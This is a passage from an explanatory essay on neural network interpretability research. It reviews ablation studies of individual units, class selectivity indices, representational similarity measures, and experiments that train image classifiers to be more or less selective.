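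Measuring the area under the curve requires only training images, so researchers might use it instead of holding back labelled images to check a network. One use for held-back images is early stopping, which means ending training when performance on new images stops improving. In an MNIST network, the area began to shrink when test loss began to diverge from training loss. In a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728.

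Researchers also use held-back images to choose training settings. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images a network processes before each weight update). The rank correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy was 0.914.

They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area:

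| | Picked by area | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| The best setting | 13% | 2% |
| One of the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| One of the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

The figures for random choice are 1, 5 and 10 out of 48. On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was 1% below the best setting's. The method was good at avoiding bad settings, though it seldom found the best one. Morcos and colleagues called these experiments proofs of principle and said that harder datasets would need further work. Anyone with enough labelled images can measure test accuracy directly, so the method would be most useful where labels are scarce.

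### Dropout and batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues argued that dropout, which removes random units during training, should protect a memorising network against the deletion of units only up to the fraction dropped in training. Such a network can withstand dropout by copying the same information into several units, but training encourages only as many copies as that fraction requires.

Suppose a network trained with a dropout fraction of 10% keeps three copies of a piece of information. The chance that dropout removes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, so a fourth copy would bring almost no benefit during training. But if an experimenter later deletes half the units, the chance of losing all three copies is about 1 in 8. If 80% of the units are deleted, it is about 1 in 2.

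Morcos and colleagues tested the effect of dropout on MNIST networks, using dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on true labels and on shuffled labels both lost little accuracy until the fraction of units deleted exceeded the dropout fraction used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout fraction, so their robustness at high levels of deletion probably did not come from dropout. Higher dropout fractions did hinder memorising, as networks took longer to learn shuffled labels and learned them less well.

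Networks trained with batch normalisation are more robust, but they can still memorise. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, batch normalisation raised a network's test accuracy on true labels from 82.00% to 85.75%, but the same network fitted random labels perfectly with or without it.

Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation to connect the two halves of their study. Since it lowers both selectivity and reliance on single directions, they proposed that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units because those units are less selective. But if selective units matter no more than the others, as their deletion experiments suggest, it isn't clear why making units less selective should make the network more robust to deletions. Batch normalisation may produce the two changes independently.

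### Comparing the insides of two networks

If memorising networks each store a list in their own way, they should also differ more from one another than networks that find the same rules. This is hard to check unit by unit because each network starts training from different random weights. Unit 12 in one network has no particular relationship to unit 12 in another, and a direction that lines up with one unit in the first network may be spread over many units in the second.

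Barrett and colleagues recommend making such comparisons with canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936 that also works when the two networks have different numbers of units. We show both networks the same images and record the activations in one layer of each. We then find the weighted sum of the first network's units and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly across the images. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. Next we find the most strongly correlated pair of weighted sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, which gives ρ₂, and so on until the smaller layer has no directions left.

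Suppose two networks both track the brightness and the roundness of objects, and that these vary independently and by equal amounts. Network B has one unit for each. In network A, unit 1 outputs brightness + roundness, and unit 2 outputs brightness + 2 × roundness. No unit in A exactly matches a unit in B, and the closest pair has a correlation of 0.89. But (2 × unit 1) − unit 2 equals brightness, and unit 2 − unit 1 equals roundness. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, which correctly shows that the two layers hold the same information.

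Maithra Raghu and colleagues brought the method to deep learning in 2017 and averaged all the correlations into one similarity score. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared networks at different stages of training with their final state and found that many of the correlations kept changing long after performance had levelled off. The corresponding directions seemed to be noise that the network did not need, but the average gave them the same weight as the others.

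They therefore gave each direction a weight α, which is larger if the direction accounts for more of the layer's activations. The weights add up to 1:

distance = 1 − (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + α₃ρ₃ + …)

If the correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance falls to 0.21, because the poorly matched third direction now has little weight.

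### Are generalising networks more alike?

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with random labels. All five memorising networks received the same random labels, so different labels could not explain any differences between them.

In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, probably because image networks need edge detectors and other simple filters whatever the labels are. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) supports this explanation. Training on random labels sometimes helped networks learn a second task, so they must have learned something useful about the images. Under some conditions the earlier training hindered them, because the later layers had become too specialised.

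In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more alike than the memorising ones, which differed from one another as much as they differed from the generalising networks. The generalising networks still varied, with distances between their later layers well above zero. Both groups' outputs agreed closely on the training images, which every network had learned to classify, but only the generalising networks still gave similar outputs on test images.

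Wider networks, which have more filters per layer, were also more alike after training. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio varied the example network from a quarter to seven times its normal width and trained five networks at each size. The distance between networks fell from about 0.47 to 0.28 as width increased, but barely changed among untrained networks. The correlation between distance and test accuracy was −0.96, and they suggested that similarity might strongly predict test accuracy. But width alone could explain this correlation, since wider networks were both more accurate and more alike. Predicting which of several equally wide networks generalises best would be a harder test of their suggestion.

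Morcos, Raghu and Bengio also used the similarity measure to compare the eighth layers of the 200 networks, which had different learning rates and starting weights. They found five clusters that matched the ablation clusters almost perfectly, which is good evidence that ablation had detected a real difference between the networks. But the clusters corresponded to the learning rates, so much of the original relationship between robustness and generalisation may reflect how the researchers trained the networks.

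### Criticism of the similarity measure

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) criticised canonical correlation for ignoring how a network mixes and scales its directions, the same property that makes the method attractive. Suppose two networks each have a layer of 1,000 units, and we show both networks the same 500 images. Each unit then gives a list of 500 numbers, and a weighted sum of 1,000 such lists can normally reproduce any list of that length. Every direction in one layer therefore has a perfect match in the other, and all the correlations are 1 even if the networks have nothing in common. Projection weighting doesn't help, because it only takes a weighted average of these correlations, which is also 1.

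The 2018 comparison of memorising and generalising networks avoided this extreme because it used tens of thousands of training images and at most 512 units per layer. Kornblith and colleagues' other criticism is more relevant to it. Networks that start from different random weights tend to agree on the directions along which their activations vary most, but canonical correlation ignores how much activations vary along each direction.

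"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" proposed a simple check for measures that compare networks. If two networks have the same design, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than any other layer. In tests on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the projection-weighted measure found the matching layer only 11.1% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The paper's preferred measure, centred kernel alignment, calculates how similarly each network treats every pair of images and then compares the results, giving more weight to the directions in which the network's activity varies most. It found the matching layer 99.3% of the time. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the design behind today's language models, where all the measures did reasonably well.

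This failure makes the 2018 finding less secure but doesn't refute it, because the finding came from comparing the same layer across groups of networks and did not depend on telling layers apart. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed with their own measure that wider networks are more alike, but they did not test networks trained on shuffled labels.

A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), does include memorising networks. It has six tests for 24 similarity measures, including the projection-weighted one. For one test, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five networks, each group with a different share of random labels. A measure passes if it rates networks in the same group as more alike than networks in different groups. But if Morcos, Raghu and Bengio were right that memorising networks differ from one another as much as from generalising ones, an accurate measure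 should fail part of this test. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general standard for what a similarity measure should capture.

### Later tests of robustness

*AL2* (2020), which introduces a training method of the same name, uses the area under the ablation curve as one check on generalisation. The results agreed with the paper's other checks. In one comparison, however, networks trained with AL2 had a larger area than networks trained without it while both still performed about equally well. This could be an early sign of a difference in performance, or it could mean that robustness and generalisation can vary separately.

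A larger test used a related measure. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, deleted individual weights instead of whole units. For each of 324 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found the smallest share of weights the network could keep before its training loss rose by more than 10%. Networks that could lose more weights generalised better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 when they removed the smallest weights first and 0.58 when they removed weights at random. (They used Kendall's version of rank correlation, which usually gives lower values than Spearman's.)

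Two details weaken the case that robustness itself produces generalisation. When Kuhn and colleagues varied one training setting at a time, the correlation was 0.70 for dropout, but only 0.23 for depth, 0.16 for width and close to zero for two other settings. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on dropout, much as the 2018 result may depend on the learning rate. A measure based on margins, the distances between training images and the boundaries between classes, did better, with a correlation of 0.81. This favours the idea that memorising networks are fragile because many images lie near a boundary. Kuhn and colleagues thought their own measure was less likely than margins to have a direct causal link with generalisation.

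How well a network's response to damage predicts generalisation also depends on the kind of damage. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, studied 550 networks from a competition on predicting generalisation, all with nearly perfect training accuracy. Like Morcos and colleagues, they summarised the curve of accuracy against increasing damage, but they disturbed the images or the output of an early layer instead of deleting units. Blending each image with another predicted generalisation better than adding random noise did, and their scores beat the winning entry on most of the competition's tasks.

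In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues studied memorisation and generalisation within the same network. They mislabelled 10% of the training images and trained networks until they had learned all the labels. Then, for one image at a time, they removed the most important units until the network changed its answer. Mislabelled images required significantly fewer removals than correctly labelled ones, often only about five. The units involved were scattered across many layers.

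This supports the 2018 finding that memorised answers are fragile, but it suggests a different reason. A memorised answer can depend on very few units. A network may therefore be easy to damage because it holds thousands of such answers, each with little backup, rather than because every answer draws on most of its capacity. Maini and colleagues also controlled where the memorising happened by reserving some units during training and switching on a particular few of them only for particular images. When they switched off all the reserved units in a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the wrongly labelled images fell from 99% to 3%, with only a minor loss on the correctly labelled ones. Many of the correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were unusual or ambiguous examples of their class.

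## Re-analyses by class, by group and by other measures

In June 2018, a few months after the DeepMind study appeared, Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba responded with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Three of them had helped develop Network Dissection, and the DeepMind result raised the question of whether the detectors found by that method matter to the network. Like the DeepMind researchers, they deleted units one at a time by setting them to zero, but they measured the loss of accuracy for each class as well as the average loss.

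### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. In the version of AlexNet trained on Places, one unit in the last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit reduced overall accuracy on the test photographs from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

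Every class has 200 test photographs, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points in another lowers it by 0.04. These two classes account for about half of the total drop of 0.2 points. Overall accuracy alone therefore understates how much the unit matters for these two classes.

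Many other units were like the bed unit. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and for more than half of the units in this layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Yet no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Each deletion also slightly raised accuracy on a few classes, which had no obvious connection to what the unit responded to.

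Zhou and colleagues also deleted units in sequence, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on one particular class. They repeated this for every class. On average, deleting five of the layer's 256 units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting the same number of units at random made almost no difference. So each class depends heavily on a small group of units. The researchers chose these units by how much their removal reduced accuracy, not by what they responded to, so the experiment doesn't show that the units are selective.

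### Averaging over ten classes and over a thousand

How much of the DeepMind result could averaging explain? Morcos and colleagues compared rankings, and dividing every unit's damage by the same number doesn't change a ranking. Averaging matters only because it favours units that do a little damage everywhere over units that do a lot of damage in one place. Suppose that deleting unit A costs one class 20 points and leaves the others alone, while deleting unit B costs every class half a point. The overall drop, in percentage points, depends on the number of classes:

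| | 10 classes | 365 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A (one class loses 20 points) | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unit B (every class loses 0.5 points) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, unit B looks 25 times as important as unit A. With ten classes, unit A looks four times as important as unit B. Averaging over classes could therefore account for much of the DeepMind result on ImageNet, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes each. If removing a selective unit from those networks had often lowered accuracy on its own class by 20 points, such units would have looked important even in the average. Instead, selectivity was almost unrelated to importance on MNIST and negatively related to it on CIFAR-10.

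Zhou and colleagues did not test networks with ten classes, so their finding does not explain these two results. Deleting a selective unit in a small classifier may do little damage even to the class it responds to, because other units carry the same information. Or accuracy on the other nine classes may rise enough to offset the loss. Later studies found some evidence for both explanations.

### Units compared with random directions

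The worst-hit class is chosen from 365 results, so even a harmless deletion would produce some drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues had a control for this. They took the space with one axis per unit, rotated it at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. This removes a random direction, slanted relative to the unit axes, and leaves everything at right angles to it intact.

In both AlexNet and the residual network, deleting a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than deleting a random direction did. Overall accuracy also fell more, but the difference was tiny. The units are therefore not just arbitrary axes, and chance alone does not explain the large losses in single classes. But a random direction is a weak baseline. A direction chosen to separate bedrooms from other scenes might matter more for recognizing bedrooms than any single unit does, and Zhou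 and colleagues did not look for one.

The training technique also affected how much a class depended on single units. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with 50% dropout in the last convolutional layer. Deleting a unit from this layer then caused a much smaller drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units there. Units in the preceding layer became more specialised, which partly offset the change. The network was also 2% less accurate. Batch normalisation reduced specialisation in every convolutional layer with little loss of accuracy, which fits the DeepMind finding that batch normalisation lowers selectivity.

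### How well selectivity predicts the damage to a class

Zhou and colleagues then correlated the selectivity index with both kinds of damage. They count a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so a negative correlation in their paper means that removing more selective units does more damage, the opposite of what it meant in the DeepMind study.

They confirmed the DeepMind result for overall accuracy, finding that ablating more selective units did less damage. The relationship was reversed for accuracy on the worst-hit class. They concluded that selectivity is a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes, and that studying such units is "necessary and meaningful".

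Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the DeepMind study, replied in their review later that year. They put the class-level correlation at about −0.22 and called it significant but relatively weak. They wrote that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but that many were unimportant.

The two groups disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data themselves. With a correlation of this size, removing the more selective of two randomly chosen units would do more damage to its worst-hit class about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if selectivity were irrelevant. The effect is real, but anyone who used selectivity to decide which units to study would often pick the wrong ones.

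Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class will lose the most accuracy when a unit is deleted. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights. On three of the networks, they trained a simple classifier to predict this class from a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. On the other two, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Using scores for how well a unit matched the concepts in Network Dissection worked about equally well, and combining several kinds of score raised the figure only to 39%.

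Still, the classifier was wrong for most units. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that the class whose accuracy drops is not always the one the unit is selective for. The bed unit, for example, responds to an object that appears in several kinds of scene, and how much accuracy drops for each scene depends on what other evidence the network has. If it can't detect the bed in a bedroom, it may still be able to use the wardrobe and curtains.

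### Deleting units in groups

Deleting units one at a time can hide the importance of information that several units share. According to Amjad and colleagues, Meyes and colleagues found that deleting a pair of units from a small MNIST network often did more damage than the two single deletions added together, as we would expect if each unit can compensate for the loss of the other.

Amjad and colleagues therefore deleted units in groups. They ranked the units of fully connected networks by selectivity or by mutual information, deleted them starting from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and compared the results with those from deleting units in random order. So that the results didn't depend on one unusual network, they averaged over 50 networks for each MNIST setting and 35 for each CIFAR-10 setting.

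When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of a network together, neither selectivity nor mutual information was a good guide to importance, as in the DeepMind study. Deleting the units with the least mutual information did even more damage than deleting units at random. But most of these units were in the first layer, where they detect general features that the second layer needs. When they ranked each layer separately, deleting the most selective or most informative units of a layer usually did more damage than deleting random ones.

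They describe the reversal as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when we pool the groups. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivity scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 8 and 10 points. Two units in a late layer have scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and deleting them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, deleting the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units the rank correlation between selectivity and lost accuracy is −0.6.

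Simpson's paradox doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer of their CIFAR-10 network separately and found either a negative relationship or none. The remaining difference could come from deleting groups of units instead of single ones, from the type of network or from the way of measuring selectivity. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with batch normalisation and in those that used an S-shaped activation function instead of one that replaces negative values with zero.

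Their CIFAR-10 networks show how redundant a layer can be. In the last of four hidden layers, which had 500 units, they had to delete roughly the 250 most informative units before the network could no longer classify images. But 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Deleting one unit from such a layer would reveal almost nothing about what that unit contributes. The third layer had 250 units, but only about 70 were active. Deleting those 70 disabled the network, while deleting all the others had a negligible effect.

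Group deletion can also miss important units if the researcher ranks units by how informative each one is on its own. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that are each unrelated to the class but together determine it, because the class is "yes" when exactly one of them is active. Each unit has zero mutual information with the class, so both would rank last, even though the network needs both.

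In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) investigated whether selective units are especially likely to have substitutes. For each unit, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible relative to the rest of its layer, then counted how many other units in the layer responded to the image more strongly than the unit itself. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, more selective units had more of these potential substitutes, especially in the early layers, where the DeepMind study had found selective units to be least important.

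This would explain the DeepMind result, but the pattern did not hold in a larger network trained on ImageNet. The measure is also indirect, because a unit with generally large activations will be more active than many others on almost any image, whether or not it could replace them. A more direct test would be to delete the selective unit together with its supposed substitutes and check whether the damage was larger than expected.

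### Selective units that help one category

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, looked at both single deletions and groups. They concentrated on the first two of the three fully connected layers that come after the convolutional ones in AlexNet and in VGG-19, a deeper ImageNet classifier. Each of these layers has 4,096 units. The researchers scored selectivity with nearly the same index as the DeepMind study and measured how much each deletion raised the loss. Here a negative correlation again means that more selective units do less damage:

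| | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| VGG-19 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

These results go further than the DeepMind study, which found no relationship in the later layers of its convolutional networks. Kanda and colleagues also found negative correlations in most of the convolutional layers. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet was one of the few exceptions. Zhou and colleagues found the bed unit in that same layer, though their network was trained on scenes.

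Deleting some of the selective units reduced the loss. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 such units in AlexNet and found that deleting one typically made the network worse at that unit's preferred category and better at the others. They concluded that selective units improve performance on one category and reduce it on the rest.

The first half of this finding is informative, but the second half follows almost automatically from how the units were chosen. The analysis included only units whose deletion improved overall performance, so if performance on the preferred category fell, performance on the other 999 categories must have risen on average. The analysis does show that an overall gain can occur despite a loss in the one category where the unit is useful, but not that selective units in general harm other categories.

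Kanda and colleagues then deleted many units of a layer at once and varied the proportions of selective and unselective units that remained. Layers with a mixture of both did better than layers with only one kind, although the single deletions had suggested that a layer with only unselective units would do best. This is good evidence that adding up the effects of single deletions can mispredict the effect of deleting a group. A few selective units may supply something that a network with only unselective units lacks, even though each selective unit seems dispensable while all the others are present.

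### What the selectivity index measures

Some of the disagreement comes from the index itself. The cat-and-dog unit described earlier scored 0.8, and we can work out the score for any number of classes. If a unit has an average activation of 1 for k out of n classes and 0 for the rest, the average over the classes other than its preferred one is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Substituting this into the index gives:

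selectivity index = (n − k) / (n + k − 2)

With n = 10 and k = 2, this again gives 0.8. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for each of the other classes also scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A high index therefore doesn't mean that a unit responds to only one class, since the cat-and-dog unit can't distinguish the two animals and the second unit clearly prefers cats but still responds to every other class.

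The problem gets worse with more classes. In the first fully connected layer of AlexNet, Kanda and colleagues found a median index of 0.90. With 1,000 categories, a unit that responded equally to 54 of them and not at all to the rest would have this score. Their example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, which corresponds to about 170 categories. They suggest that "relatively non-selective" might be a better name for these units. So on ImageNet, the question was often whether fairly selective units matter less than moderately selective ones.

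*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) compared the index with other measures on AlexNet. The strictest of these counts a unit as selective for a class only if every image of that class activates it more than any image outside the class. Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet that met this standard. Jeffrey Bowers, one of the researchers, had earlier found units that did in networks trained to remember several words in a row. One of them responded more to every word containing the letter "j" than to any word without it. Gale and colleagues concluded that the index and a measure based on the images that activate a unit most both make units look much more selective than they are.

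In their longer follow-up, Gale and colleagues proposed using measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how well people tell a signal from noise. One of them, informedness, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best threshold. If a unit's activation is above that threshold for 90% of cat images and 30% of all other images, its informedness is 0.6. Unlike the index, this measure accounts for the overlap between classes. As with the monarch unit described earlier, even AlexNet's most selective units missed many images of their class, produced many false alarms, or both.

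This criticism applies to both sides of the debate. Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector if the area where it is active and the outlined concept overlap by more than 4% of the area that the two cover between them. If the active area and the outline of a lamp each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough. Feature maps are too coarse for a perfect match, but this is a generous standard. Gale and colleagues tested several units that had met it in other networks and again found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. The DeepMind study found that units with a high index are unimportant, but it may therefore not have tested any true object detectors, because its networks may not have contained any.

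The kind of selectivity measured also matters. Besides the deletion experiment described earlier, Ukita found, according to Leavitt and Morcos, that networks with more orientation-selective units tended to generalise better. This work and the DeepMind study could be describing the same units, even though their results may look opposed. The vertical edge detector scores low for class selectivity and high for orientation selectivity, so if it is important, it is evidence against the importance of selectivity in the DeepMind study and evidence for it in Ukita's.

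### What does predict importance

Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, a measure from pruning research, predicted both the drop in overall accuracy and the drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class. This may be because large weights tend to produce large activations.

But weight size can't be the whole explanation. In a network that replaces negative values with zero, we can double a unit's incoming weights and constant term and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's answers. The unit's activations double, but each later unit receives the same input as before. The unit is no more important, even though the sum of its incoming weights has doubled. Weight size is therefore useful only to the extent that training leaves the units of a layer on roughly the same scale.

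In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) grouped units by both selectivity and activity. For a given class, they sorted the units of each layer into four bands by how much more strongly they responded to that class than to others. They then split each band into four by average activity, which gave 16 equal groups, each with 256 units in AlexNet's large fully connected layers. They deleted one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 possible answers.

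In all four networks tested, deleting the group with the highest selectivity and activity did the most damage. In AlexNet, it usually did far more damage than deleting neighbouring groups, including those that were equally selective but less active. Deleting this group from one layer made the correct answer fall by almost 300 places for photographs of bookcases. For juncos, a small bird, deleting any group from any layer made it fall by no more than 60 places. In two newer networks, several other groups mattered too.

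Hayne and colleagues suggest that the DeepMind study found little because it pooled highly active selective units with nearly silent ones. Both kinds can score the same on the selectivity index, which depends on the ratio of the two averages. Hayne and colleagues instead measured selectivity as the difference between the averages, so a nearly silent unit could not score highly.

They also trained simple decoders to recognise the class from each group's activations. The decoders did well both with units that responded strongly to the class and with units that responded much more to everything else. Deleting the second group had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. This is partly a consequence of the method, because deletion sets a unit's activation to zero, and a unit that barely responds to bookcases is already close to zero for an image of a bookcase. Still, the result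 clearly shows that a group of units can carry information about a class even when removing the group does not harm the network's ability to recognise that class.

In the most recent test of weight size, *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) call each weight a "neuron", but setting one to zero removes a single connection rather than a whole unit. They ranked all the weights in a network by size and, separately, by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one. At best, slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by accuracy loss.

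The researchers describe this overlap as low, but two unrelated lists would share only about 10%. They acknowledge that removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the second ranking is noisy. This noise would make the overlap look smaller than it is. Weight size seems to be a real but crude guide to importance, much as selectivity is to the damage to single classes.

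Larger disturbances gave a clearer result. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, adding the same small amount to each of the largest tenth of the weights lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. When the researchers removed a tenth of the weights at a time and retrained the rest, the networks could make up for the loss of any tenth except the one containing the largest weights.

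When Chen, Yin and colleagues divided the largest tenth of weights into smaller groups, they traced most of the lasting damage in the residual networks to a narrow band around the top 0.1% of all weights. Retraining almost fully repaired the damage from removing other large weights. They did not report how much these results varied between training runs. Removing so many large weights may also simply leave a network with too little capacity. Their ranking doesn't show which units matter, because a single filter in the last layer of the example network has 4,608 weights, and a few critical ones could be scattered across many filters.

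## Training networks to be more or less selective

Deleting units from a finished network can't show whether the network had to develop selective units. Even if deleting the bed unit described above makes a network worse at recognising bedrooms, a network trained without such a unit might recognise them just as well by spreading the same information over twenty units. Conversely, a selective unit that a finished network can lose without harm may have been useful earlier in training.

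To settle this, researchers need networks trained to be more or less selective than usual. Morcos had by then moved to Facebook AI Research, where he worked with Matthew Leavitt, who had studied working memory in the primate prefrontal cortex. Leavitt and Morcos included selectivity in the quantity that training minimises, so they could raise or lower it and measure the effect on accuracy.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

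An image classifier normally learns by minimising cross-entropy, the loss described earlier. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, the selectivity regulariser:

loss = cross-entropy − α × μ_SI

Here μ_SI is the network's mean selectivity. The researchers averaged the selectivity index over the units in each layer, then averaged the layer means so that deeper layers, which have more units, wouldn't dominate. For example, if a layer of 64 units averages 0.1 and a layer of 512 units averages 0.5, the mean of the two layers is 0.3, but the mean over all 576 units is 0.46.

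The number α sets the strength and direction of the effect. Because training minimises the loss, a negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. Suppose a network has a cross-entropy of 1.20 and a mean selectivity of 0.35, and a change in the weights would lower selectivity to 0.22 but raise cross-entropy to 1.25. With α = −1, this change lowers the loss from 1.55 to 1.47, so training favours it. With α = 1, the same change raises the loss from 0.85 to 1.03, so training works against it.

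This only works because the index changes smoothly with the weights. Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss, and a count of the images above some threshold would change in jumps. Leavitt and Morcos left the output layer out of the regulariser because each output unit gives the score for one class and so has to be selective.

### Less selectivity, and more

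They trained an 18-layer residual network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training images each. On CIFAR-10, they trained a 20-layer residual network and a version of VGG16, an older convolutional design. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies from different random starting weights.

| Network | Cut in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | up 2 points |
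| 18-layer, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| 20-layer, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times | none |
| 20-layer, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | down about 1 point |

On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60% at α = −1, and every tested value between −0.1 and −2.5 improved it. Accuracy fell below that of ordinary networks only after mean selectivity had dropped to about 0.10.

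The 2018 study had left open whether selective units harm a network. In these experiments, the usual amount of selectivity seemed to hurt the Tiny ImageNet network's performance but had little effect on the CIFAR-10 networks. I would put more weight on the CIFAR-10 results.

Almost any penalty can improve accuracy by keeping a network from fitting its training images too closely, and this may explain some of the gain on Tiny ImageNet. Comparing the selectivity penalty with an equally strong penalty on something else would help separate this general effect from the effect of reducing selectivity.

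The benefit of reducing selectivity also depended on the layer. Leavitt and Morcos found that penalising selectivity only in the first three layers improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and hardly changed it on CIFAR-10. Penalising it only in the last three layers raised accuracy by less than half a point on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it on CIFAR-10. They concluded that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones. The case against selectivity is therefore weaker in the late layers, which matter most for the debate about cat neurons.

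Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy had fallen to about 25% by α = 5. At α = 2, it was about 6 percentage points lower than with a selectivity penalty of the same size. Leavitt and Morcos had expected extra selectivity either to help or to make no difference, so they looked for less interesting explanations for the drop.

One possible explanation for the loss of accuracy was that the regulariser had left the network with less capacity. In the 20-layer network, many units stopped responding to any image. The researchers switched to an activation function that shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy barely recovered. Another possibility was that units had raised their selectivity index by responding weakly to a few images and not at all to almost all the others. But at α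 = 0.7, when accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already fallen by 5 points, most units still responded to over 80% of the images.

### Had the selectivity only moved?

The regulariser penalises selectivity in individual units, so a network could reduce the penalty by moving the selectivity into combinations of units. Suppose unit 1 averages 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, while unit 2 averages 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. With only these two classes, each unit has a selectivity index of 0.2. But 3 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 averages 5 for cats and 0 for dogs, which gives an index of 1. The next layer can easily calculate this weighted sum, so the network could still use the selective signal.

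Leavitt and Morcos checked in two ways whether the regulariser had only remixed the units. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which treats two layers as identical if one is a remixed version of the other. If remixing were the only change, a regularised network should be as close to an ordinary network as to another regularised one. For each value of α, they compared 190 pairs of regularised networks with 400 pairs of one regularised and one ordinary network. The regularised and ordinary networks were further apart than the regularised networks were from each other at every strength except the weakest on Tiny ImageNet, and the gap grew as the penalty increased.

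So the regulariser did more than recombine the units' activity. But this check can't show what else changed. A network might keep all its selectivity in directions that combine several units and still differ from ordinary networks in some other way.

The second check tested whether the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to other directions in a layer's activity. For each layer, a program searched for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest mean selectivity index, using one set of images to find the directions and another to score them. These directions were always more selective than the units, as expected from a search that tries to maximise selectivity. But they too became less selective as the penalty increased, which suggests that the network had lost selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos call the result an upper bound, though it is one only if the search found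 the most selective directions.

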